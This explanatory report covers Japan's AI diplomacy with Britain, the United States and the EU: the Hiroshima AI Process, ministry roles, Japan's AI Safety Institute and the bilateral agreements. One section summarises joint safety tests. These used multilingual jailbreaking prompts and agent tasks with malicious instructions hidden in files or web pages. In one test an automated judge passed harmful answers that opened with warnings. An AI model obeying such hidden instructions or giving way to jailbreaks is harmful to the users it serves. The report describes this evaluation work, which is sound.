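# Japan's bilateral AI diplomacy with the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

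## Who conducts Japan's AI diplomacy and what the Hiroshima AI Process is

Since 2022 Japan has included artificial intelligence in leaders' statements, memoranda and partnership documents with the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. These texts record plans to cooperate on AI safety testing, research and compatible rules, but none creates a legal duty. Several refer to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary norms for AI developers that Japan started in the Group of Seven (G7) in 2023.

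### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders called for the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its web page *AI Diplomacy* that the purpose of the Process is to consider the international governance of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code).

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders issued a short list of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI. In a statement that day (G7, 2023), they told their ministers to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The leaders endorsed that framework in December. It extended the principles to "all AI actors", including users, but kept the code for developers only.

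The code's 11 actions cover areas such as assessing risks, securing models, reporting incidents, sharing information and labelling AI-generated content. The code is not legally binding, and no G7 government has committed to punishing companies that ignore it.

Japan then looked for support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in a speech at the OECD. Some 49 countries and regions had joined, according to the Associated Press' *‘We must also confront the dark side of AI’* (2024), but Kishida did not name them. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, and a parallel Partners Community had 38 companies and international organisations, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The most recent official figure for the Friends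 Group is "about 70", which the parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, 大西 (Onishi), gave at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in 2026 (*ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント*). A government only has to support the "spirit" of the Process to join, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), so the count is a fair measure of Japan's diplomatic reach but not of what members do at home.

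The 2023 texts did not say how anyone would check whether developers followed the code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to devise a way. *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the finished design to 26 December 2024 and describes it as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance". That description is generous, because the mechanism the OECD opened in February 2025 is a questionnaire. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a company answers structured questions built around the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers under the company's name. The OECD does not review or verify the answers, and it warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code.

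Nineteen organisations answered in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025 as *A milestone in international AI transparency*. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with simpler forms for small firms, separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and new material on AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to fill it in. By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from about 44 organisations, with 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

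The 44 organisations on the list include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the Japanese firms NEC, Fujitsu and NTT, all of which reported in both years. They also include the Paris public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. The French developer Mistral AI pledged a report in May 2026 but had none on the list six months later. Amazon and SoftBank also pledged reports, but only their 2025 reports appear. Eleven of the organisations are Japanese, ten are French and none is British.

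### Which ministry does what

The foreign ministry (MOFA) is one of several bodies that handle AI abroad, and often a junior one. The best evidence is the government's allocation of tasks in *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which puts a double circle beside the ministry that coordinates each piece of work. In the table, MIC is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and METI is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

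| Task in the July 2026 plan | Coordinating body | Others named |
|---|---|---|
| Work with foreign AI safety institutes; promotion of the Hiroshima AI Process | Cabinet Office | MIC, MOFA, METI |
| Friends Group; cooperation with Southeast Asia and the Global South | MIC | MOFA, METI |
| An AI summit in Japan | Cabinet Office | MOFA |
| Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including work with foreign agencies | Cabinet Secretariat | MOFA and ten others |
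| International talks on military AI | MOFA | Ministry of Defense |
| Help for Japan's AI industry in overseas markets | MOFA | Digital Agency, MIC, METI and others |
| International technical standards | METI | none |

The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries. MIC, which oversees telecommunications, has handled the Hiroshima AI Process at G7 digital ministers' meetings. METI's interest is industrial. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, a talk on competitiveness and AI safety, 鶴岡 (2025), an official of METI's AI Industry Strategy Office, presented AI as a chance to shrink Japan's deficit in digital services, which reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. The office's main programme, GENIAC, has helped Japanese model builders obtain computing power and data since February 2024. MIC and METI jointly write the government's AI guidelines for business. The Digital Agency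 runs the state's own digital services and coordinates none of the international tasks in the table.

The signatories and participants in the bilateral texts follow the same pattern. The Digital Agency, MIC and METI represent Japan in the Digital Partnerships with the EU and the UK. The minister for science and technology policy, who works from the Cabinet Office, signed the October 2025 technology memorandum with the United States for Japan. MOFA is most prominent when leaders or foreign ministers meet, because it prepares those meetings and their statements.

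Inside MOFA, AI belongs mainly to economic diplomacy. The ministry files its AI page under that heading, and its annual Diplomatic Bluebook, *外交青書2026* (外務省, 2026), covers AI in the chapter on the economy. In August 2025 MOFA reorganised its Economic Affairs Bureau, adding divisions for economic diplomacy strategy and economic security, and it lists AI rule-making among the aims of the change. MOFA handles security questions separately. *Japan Foreign Ministry Sets Up Cyber Security Policy Division* (Jiji Press) reports that on 1 September 2026 the ministry created the division in its Foreign Policy Bureau in response to AI-driven attacks. The division coordinates with allies and takes part in international rule-making.

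MOFA also began choosing AI officers in November 2025, one for each of 156 embassies and 11 delegations to international organisations, according to the Asia News Network's *‘AI officials’ to be assigned to Japan’s embassies to gather information* (2025). Their job is to report on AI in the host country, promote bilateral work and help Japanese AI firms sell abroad.

The partnerships listed on the AI page of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) show where the ministry puts its own effort. The list covers India, Southeast Asia, Central Asia, Africa and, since April 2026, France, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. This is partly because that section of the page is mostly about the Global South, and probably also because other ministries run much of the work with those three partners.

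This division of labour is still changing. On 20 October 2026 the cabinet created an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council to push AI use across government, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置*. The chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI and digital reform co-chair it. The council's remit is domestic, but it moves AI policy closer to the prime minister's circle and further from any single ministry.

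### Japan's AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems or develops methods for testing them. Japan set up its own, Japan AISI, in 2024, and most of the bilateral texts since then include a task for it. It is a small organisation whose secretariat is based in the public Information-technology Promotion Agency and takes direction from the Cabinet Office and 12 other ministries and agencies, including MOFA. Its partners are five research and technical bodies, including the host agency.

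In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute reported having about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. It listed about 200 staff at its British counterpart (UK AISI) and about 60 each at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules, and says its several layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. It also says civil service pay limits whom it can hire.

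Its formal role is to assist the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, to gather knowledge from industry, and to work with similar bodies abroad. That role gives it no power to compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so any access it gets is voluntary. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic.

Japan AISI's technical capacity is also limited, though less so than its size suggests. It has published guides to safety evaluation and to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released free software and test data that put those guides into practice, so that a Japanese company can check its own AI product. It has also taken part in joint tests with the International Network of AI institutes. In March 2026 it lacked an in-house facility for independent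 tests of the most capable models, but wrote that it "will start building" one, with tests for misuse of frontier AI to follow. A foreign partner can therefore expect methods, Japanese-language expertise and help with standards from Japan AISI, but not yet the pre-release testing of frontier models that the larger institutes do.

Japan's first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. On 10 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to strengthen the institute and review the AI law so that the government can evaluate high-performance AI, according to her office's record of the meeting (首相官邸, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). The wording suggests that the government thinks it needs a stronger legal basis as well as more staff.

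### The AI law and the Basic Plan

That law, the AI Act of 2025, came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It is mainly meant to promote AI and, unlike the EU's AI Act, carries no fines for developers. Article 16 provides for government research and studies into AI problems, and Japan AISI expects to give technical help with this work on matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. Article 18 requires a national plan, the AI Basic Plan.

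The cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. The government released a draft of the second plan on 19 June 2026 with the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks in mind, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in particular, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

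Two passages of the plan concern foreign governments. The one on cybersecurity commits ministries to "further cooperation with foreign government agencies, AI developers, and others", but names no country and sets no date. In the other, Japan's Cabinet Office describes exchanges of views on evaluation and standards with CAISI, UK AISI "and others". It does not name the EU AI Office, though "others" might include it. The omission does not necessarily mean a cooler relationship, but the two institutes it names are technical bodies like Japan's own, whereas the EU AI Office also enforces a law.

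The plan's second theme is avoiding "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" in AI. This is somewhat at odds with Japan's aim of working more closely with like-minded countries, because one of them, the United States, is home to most of the leading developers.

A government panel met on 26 October 2026 and moved towards setting up a working group to discuss amending Japan's AI Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). If an amendment gave Japan AISI a right to test models, it would change the institute's role as a partner to its foreign counterparts.

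### What the documents commit a government to

Japan's parliament, the Diet, must approve major treaties. For example, according to the Foreign Ministry's Bluebook, Japan signed the agreement for Britain to join the Pacific trade pact CPTPP in July 2023, the Diet approved it that December, and it entered into force a year later. Japan has signed one such treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It did so in February 2025, but signing alone does not make Japan a party to the convention.

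Japan's AI texts with the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU are joint statements, memoranda of cooperation and partnerships. A joint statement records what leaders or ministers agreed at a meeting and is often unsigned. A memorandum of cooperation is usually signed and gives more detail about who will work on what, within existing budgets and laws. A partnership is a standing framework, normally with regular meetings at which officials have to account for progress. No court enforces these texts, and a government that does nothing risks only some embarrassment at the next meeting.

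These texts can still have effects, mostly by giving officials a mandate and a date. Japan and India launched an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025. Their foreign ministers set up a dialogue under it in January 2026, and the first session took place in Mumbai and Bengaluru that April. Whatever its title, a text that names an agency, a task and a next meeting is more likely to lead to further work than one that expresses a shared vision.

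## The United Kingdom: from the 2023 Hiroshima Accord to the 2026 technology partnership

Japan's agreements with the United Kingdom became more specific about AI between 2023 and 2026. In the Hiroshima Accord of May 2023, the two prime ministers promised discussions on AI but did not assign them to any agency. The Frontier Technology Partnership of June 2026 assigns tasks to the two countries' AI safety institutes and provides for a new high-level dialogue. However, the institutes do most of their joint technical work in a ten-member network rather than bilaterally.

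### The Hiroshima Accord

Prime Ministers Rishi Sunak and Fumio Kishida agreed the Accord in Hiroshima on 18 May 2023, according to the UK government's notice *The Hiroshima Accord* (2023). It is a political document on defence, trade, energy and science, and AI comes up in three places in its text.

In the opening statement, the leaders pledged to work together to keep a "strategic advantage" in emerging technologies such as AI and quantum. Further on, they promised to speed up work under the UK–Japan Digital Partnership, a 2022 framework for digital policy, where they listed AI alongside the diversification of telecoms suppliers and the free flow of data between countries.

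Under a separate paragraph devoted to AI, the two governments would discuss "human-centric and trustworthy AI", governance based on shared values, and interoperability between their governance frameworks, so that a developer could meet both countries' rules with the same work. They would also work closely on generative AI and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie many AI products.

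The leaders were less specific about AI than about other subjects in the Hiroshima Accord, and they set no deadline and chose no ministry for it. For critical minerals, they set an end-of-year deadline for a memorandum. For trade and industry, they created a ministerial dialogue between Japan's METI and Britain's Department for Business and Trade.

The Hiroshima Accord does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process because G7 leaders called for the Process at their summit, which opened the day after the Accord. It does not mention AI safety institutes either, because neither country had one yet.

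The Accord has lasted better as a statement of diplomatic status than as a plan for AI. In April 2026, foreign ministers Yvette Cooper and Toshimitsu Motegi still cited it as the document that confirmed the two countries as "Enhanced Global Strategic Partners" (UK government, *Japan-UK Foreign Ministers' Strategic Dialogue 2026*, 2026).

### From the 2023 safety summit to January 2026

Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute the next month, and it opened in February 2024. The institute's introduction to its work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), lists both the Hiroshima AI Process and the British summit as background to its creation. The summit therefore probably shaped Japanese policy more than the AI paragraph of the Accord did, although the institute's own short timeline is weak evidence of cause.

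The published record shows only modest direct contact between the two institutes since then. In its annual report of March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute listed the United Kingdom among 11 foreign partners with which it had exchanged views. Its staff also met British representatives to the international committee on AI standards, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, during work on how to certify AI systems.

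Prime Ministers Sanae Takaichi and Keir Starmer met in Japan on 31 January 2026 for about 20 minutes, then continued over dinner. They upgraded cooperation on cybersecurity to a "Strategic Cyber Partnership", revived a joint science committee that had not met for three years, and confirmed plans for joint research on 6G networks under the Digital Partnership. *Japan-UK Summit Meeting and Working Dinner (Summary)* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, does not mention AI.

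The two leaders may still have discussed AI. The UK-Japan 21st Century Group, a forum of politicians, officials and business people, records in its March 2026 summary, *日英21世紀委員会第42回合同会議 議長総括* (2026), that they saw room for more cooperation on frontier technology and AI. That month, Japan's embassy in London and JETRO, the Japanese trade promotion agency, brought together officials, researchers and start-ups from both countries, according to the embassy's *Japan–UK AI Cooperation Promotion Event* (2026).

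### The Frontier Technology Partnership

Starmer and Takaichi signed the Frontier Technology Partnership in London on 14 June 2026. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* lists AI first among 11 fields, ahead of quantum computing, space and nuclear energy.

The first half of the AI paragraph is about industry. The two countries want to be "AI makers and not just AI takers". They plan to do joint research on AI for science, link their strengths in AI chips more closely, and make supply chains more resilient. These aims fit the concern about dependence expressed in Japan's AI Basic Plan.

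The second half covers safety and governance. Japan AISI and UK AISI are to deepen their work on "the science of AI evaluation", meaning better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how they fail. They are to do this work through the International Network, so the bilateral commitment relies on a multilateral body.

The two governments also promised to promote the Hiroshima AI Process further and to look for overlaps between their AI programmes in the Global South. This was a small commitment for Britain, which had already endorsed the Process as a G7 member. In November 2026 the OECD's list of company reports still had no British entry.

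Britain will also support Japan in hosting an AI summit after Switzerland hosts one in 2027. The partnership gives no date or city for the Japanese summit. Japan's Cabinet Office is in charge of the plan.

The most concrete new arrangement is a high-level dialogue on AI, but the two governments did not specify who would chair it or when it would meet. It is unclear whether it has met. Japan held its first such dialogue with France in Paris on 19 June, five days after the London signing. According to the *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA), a senior diplomat from each country chaired the meeting, and companies joined for the second part. If the British dialogue follows this model, MOFA will have a larger role in it than it has in the Digital Partnership.

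The 2026 text is much clearer than the Accord about who should do what. But its AI paragraph drops the 2023 aim of interoperability between governance frameworks and no longer mentions generative AI or foundation models. The text still includes a general promise, covering all 11 fields, to coordinate on international standards and regulation. The emphasis has moved from making rules compatible towards building industry and improving tests.

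### The International Network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as reflecting the group's changing priorities. The new name also drops the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

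The Network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the reports on all three.

| Test | Subject | Britain's role | Japan's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model (Llama 3.1 405B) on three benchmarks | Led with the US and Singapore | None documented |
| February 2025 | Two models' safeguards in ten languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Led the cybersecurity tests | Co-led the language tests with Singapore and ran its own in Japanese |
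| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages; separate cybersecurity tests | Led the cybersecurity tests | Translated, checked and analysed results; no model runs recorded |

The February 2025 language test is Japan's largest contribution. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The prompts, some of which came from a Japanese dataset, covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

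Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model rated whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm, and people at the institutes rated the answers in their own languages. Japan repeated the Japanese test on a slightly different computing set-up to see whether the results changed.

Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

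The most important finding for Japan is that the automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate for any of the ten languages. Often the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge passed the answer because it was factual and cautious, but the human reviewer failed it because it seemed to encourage the test. Developers that rely on automated scoring could therefore overrate how safe their models are in Japanese. Correcting this takes Japanese speakers, whom Japan AISI can supply more easily than its larger British counterpart.

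The figures are only indicative because they come from two models and a single run in each language, with few reviewers. Some translated prompts also made little sense outside their original culture.

The July 2025 test covered AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or file search. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, in which each of two agents received 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third group contained harmless tasks that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

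*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These rates are lower than in the earlier test, but they do not measure danger alone, because an agent also failed some harmless tasks if it refused the request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such failures to use the tools. The tools were simulated, and the agents sometimes detected this. The two automated judges' verdicts differed from human verdicts in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

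Japan's part in this test was smaller. Japan, Australia and South Korea checked Singapore's assessments of the English results, and Japan also translated and assessed the Japanese tasks. Adan and colleagues found no record that Japan ran any models, though they caution that the reports may leave out some of what participants did.

The British-led part tested two models on 119 hacking exercises. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The set of exercises affected the success rate most, while letting the models work with more text made almost no difference beyond a certain point. Seah and colleagues do not list Japan among the contributors to this part, so the British and Japanese institutes mostly worked on separate halves of the project.

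In February 2025, the United Kingdom and Japan again worked largely on separate parts of a joint exercise. They led it with Singapore, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), but the United Kingdom worked on cybersecurity while Japan worked on languages. Japan AISI did translate the cybersecurity benchmarks, the clearest case of one institute working on the other's part.

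Adan and colleagues found no further joint test published by October 2026. The Network has moved towards written guidance instead. Before a summit in India in February 2026, its members agreed on some principles for evaluation, including testing across languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. At a meeting in Seoul later that year, they completed their first guide to good practice, which is for outside organisations that test AI models and covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes wrote follow-up papers on open questions (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026), but Japan's institute did not.

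None of this group work depends on an agreement between London and Tokyo. The bilateral part consists of the political texts, the Digital Partnership, the planned dialogue and the exchanges of views. Other pairs of members have gone further. After the agent test, the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran their own test of whether agents leak data in 12 routine office and web tasks, and published it as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). According to the UK government, UK AISI made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in 2026. The Frontier Technology Partnership contains no plan for a similar test or agreement between the British and Japanese institutes.

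### Early access to American models

UK AISI tests some of the most capable American models before their public release, which has made it an attractive partner. After it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Kendall planned to cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" and gave France, Germany and Canada as examples, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Japan was not among her examples, but it signed its own partnership with Britain less than seven weeks later.

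In October 2026, several media outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until US authorities had assessed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that the government had worked with Washington to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Narayan added that the institute had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had held back from the public over safety concerns. The episode shows how much British access depends on American consent, even though the institute is large and well regarded.

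It is unclear whether Japan AISI has comparable access. Its October 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers the exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). This is different from a right to test unreleased models. The institute also had no test facility of its own in March 2026, so it could have made little use of early access then.

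### A new British government

Starmer left office within weeks of signing the partnership. By 23 July 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister and had appointed Ed Miliband foreign secretary. Jiji Press' *Japan, Britain Vow to Strengthen Security Cooperation* (2026) reports that Miliband met Motegi in Manila that day and that the two affirmed closer security cooperation, including on the fighter jet their countries are developing with Italy. Because the partnership is not binding, its AI plans depend on how much the new government supports them.

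The early signs are favourable. On 4 November Corin Robertson, the next British ambassador to Japan, called for stronger cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Robertson indicated that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote international cooperation on the safe use of AI, according to Jiji Press' *Next British Envoy to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026). The presidency gives Britain and Japan a second forum for AI in the year of the Swiss summit, before Japan hosts its own.

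## The United States: from the April 2024 joint statement to the 2025 technology agreement

Japan and the United States changed the purpose of their AI cooperation between 2024 and 2026. In April 2024 their leaders promised to advance the Hiroshima AI Process and to have their new AI safety institutes work more closely together. In October 2025 the two governments told the institutes to promote AI innovation, and they left the Hiroshima AI Process out of their main technology agreement. Their newest joint texts are mostly about research computing, supply chains and keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. Before the change, the institutes had published little bilateral work that a new policy could cut.

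### The April 2024 joint statement

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida issued the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders’ Statement* on 10 April 2024, during Kishida's official visit to Washington. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is 11 pages long and mentions AI in six places, all in the first half.

The April 2024 joint statement has one sentence on AI safety. In it, the leaders said they were "committed to further advancing the Hiroshima AI Process" and to strengthening collaboration between the two countries' AI safety institutes, which were both only a few months old. They did not give the institutes a task or a deadline.

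| AI provision | Who pays or does the work | What the governments undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process and safety institutes | The two governments | To advance the Process and strengthen the institutes' collaboration |
| Fighter pilot training, including AI and advanced simulators | A joint working group | To set up the group and explore options |
| Leadership in AI and other critical technologies | Researchers and private investors | To strengthen their "shared role as global leaders" |
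| AI for science | RIKEN (a Japanese public research institute) and Argonne National Laboratory in the US | Nothing new; the leaders welcomed the project |
| University research, $110 million | NVIDIA, Arm, Amazon, Microsoft and a group of Japanese companies | Nothing; the leaders applauded it |
| AI and cloud facilities in Japan, $2.9 billion | Microsoft | Nothing; the leaders welcomed it |

All the AI funding with a stated amount is private. The $110 million pays for two research partnerships, one between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba, the other between Carnegie Mellon University and Keio University. Microsoft's investment also covers workforce training and a research laboratory. The leaders' praise gave these projects some prestige, but neither government promised to add to them or to make sure that the companies paid.

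The RIKEN–Argonne project is different because two public laboratories run it under an arrangement they had just revised. The leaders announced no budget for it.

The joint statement was firmer on quantum computing than on AI safety. It gave the two countries' AI safety institutes half a sentence, but on quantum computing the leaders celebrated a signed memorandum between Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. Both organisations were also connected to the safety institutes. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, and AIST is one of Japan AISI's five partner bodies.

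### The crosswalks

The clearest joint product of the safety institutes' first year was a pair of "crosswalks", tables that match each item in one country's guidance with the nearest item in the other's. They covered two voluntary documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and METI first issued in April 2024. The first crosswalk, published later that April, compared the documents' terms, and the second, published in September, compared their contents more fully.

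An example shows why such a table is needed. Suppose a company sells a system that screens loan applications, and the company writes a file explaining how the system reaches a decision and what a given score means. In the American framework, that file belongs under "explainable and interpretable", one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The Japanese guidelines have no principle with that name among their ten common principles, and treat explainability and interpretability as part of transparency.

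A company that keeps a record of where its training data came from can use the same record in the United States and Japan, but it has to label it differently. NIST discusses such records under "accountable and transparent", which it treats as a single characteristic. The Japanese guidelines separate transparency from accountability and put traceability under accountability.

Japan's ten principles include fair competition, education and innovation, which have no direct equivalent among NIST's seven characteristics. These three principles concern markets and society more than the qualities of a particular system.

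A crosswalk can save a company work and show officials where two approaches differ. Neither government agreed to accept compliance with one document as proof of compliance with the other, so a crosswalk does not amount to mutual recognition. The 2024 crosswalks also describe an edition of the guidelines that Japan has since replaced twice. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, MIC and METI issued version 1.1 in April 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026.

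Japan AISI has since tried to turn the earlier comparisons of guidelines into a general method. In its March 2026 report, it proposed a standard procedure, the "resource cross-walk", for comparing guides, test datasets and other materials, and it planned a discussion paper on the subject. The institute presented the procedure as a tool for any set of documents and did not describe it as a project with the United States.

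### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US Department of Commerce announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after Biden signed an executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept much of the technical remit. It was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also directed it to assess AI systems from rival countries and to defend American companies against foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

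Japan's partner institute in the US now had a commercial and strategic brief as well as a scientific one. The Japan AI Safety Institute noted that AI safety in the US had expanded to include national security. Its March 2026 report still put the American institute's old name first, calling it "the U.S. AISI (CAISI)".

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The two governments wrote the new approach into the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which they signed in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, signed for the Cabinet Office, and Michael Kratsios signed for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Japan's foreign ministry was not a party. AI comes first in the memorandum, which also covers 6G, medicines, quantum technology, fusion and space.

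The AI section has eight areas of work. Two are about research and computing, and name funding bodies such as the Japan Science and Technology Agency and the US National Science Foundation. A third is about education and children's use of technology. The other five have more to do with policy:

- **AI policy:** The governments will promote "pro-innovation" policy and the adoption of an AI ecosystem led by Japan and the United States.
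- **Exports:** They will promote sales of the full "stack", meaning everything from hardware and models to applications and the related standards.
- **Technology protection:** They will rigorously enforce existing protection measures, strengthen those for sensitive technologies and make supply chains more resilient. The memorandum does not define these measures, but they most likely include export controls.
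- **Guidelines:** They will improve mutual understanding of each other's AI guidelines, with the aim of harmonising practices where that makes sense and encouraging interoperability.
- **The institutes:** They will work on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between Japan AISI and CAISI.

The refocused partnership has "a shared mission to promote AI innovation" through secure and trustworthy AI. The institutes are to help write industry standards and develop good practice in metrology, the science of measurement. In AI, metrology includes checking whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure and whether a second laboratory would get the same result. The institutes are also to improve understanding of advanced models and of AI in particular sectors, so that more people and firms adopt it.

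The White House began its account of the Japanese deal in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* with coordinated AI exports that would "advance American interests". It mentioned refocusing the institutes' partnership on measurement and standards but omitted the work on understanding advanced models. It used nearly the same words for South Korea's institute, so the change was a general American policy and not a judgement on Japan's institute.

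The export plans could help or hinder the AI Basic Plan's aim of making Japan less dependent on any one country. Joint exports could give Japanese chip, robotics and software firms a share of a larger market, but a jointly led ecosystem could leave Japan more reliant on American models.

The memorandum creates no legal rights or duties and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. Cole Donovan, a former US science official at the Federation of American Scientists, compared the memorandum to earlier non-binding statements on quantum research. *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025) reported his view that it could lead to significant collaboration with enough support, but that tangible results might take years. The State Department had also just closed the office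 that looked after the country's international science agreements.

The memorandum does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Cabinet Office, which signed for Japan, now coordinates the Japanese government's promotion of the Process. American policy is a better explanation. According to McKenzie, Kratsios said in a speech in Japan on the day of the signing, "We reject global governance of AI innovation", and presented bilateral agreements as the alternative. The omission did not take the United States out of the Process, and American developers have continued to file reports under it.

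### AI for science after the deal

The research part of the deal has produced the most visible follow-up. Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi met in Washington in March 2026, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* lists two new AI documents. The US Department of Energy and Japan's education and science ministry signed a statement of intent on AI-enabled scientific discovery, high-performance computing and quantum technology. Argonne and RIKEN signed a memorandum with Fujitsu and NVIDIA to speed up work on new computing architectures.

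The Argonne–RIKEN partnership is the most durable AI project in the relationship. Biden and Kishida welcomed it in 2024, the 2025 technology agreement named RIKEN among the research bodies, and the two laboratories brought in two large companies in 2026. The partnership has survived a change of leader in both countries, probably because the laboratories have their own staff and machines and the two governments do not have to agree on how to govern AI.

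The same fact sheet contains nothing on the safety institutes or the Hiroshima AI Process. The only work the White House explicitly credited to the Technology Prosperity Deal was on biotechnology and medicine supply chains. The United States also welcomed Japan's promise to build a secure and "sovereign" cloud platform for government data so that the allies could share information more easily.

### Was safety cooperation downgraded?

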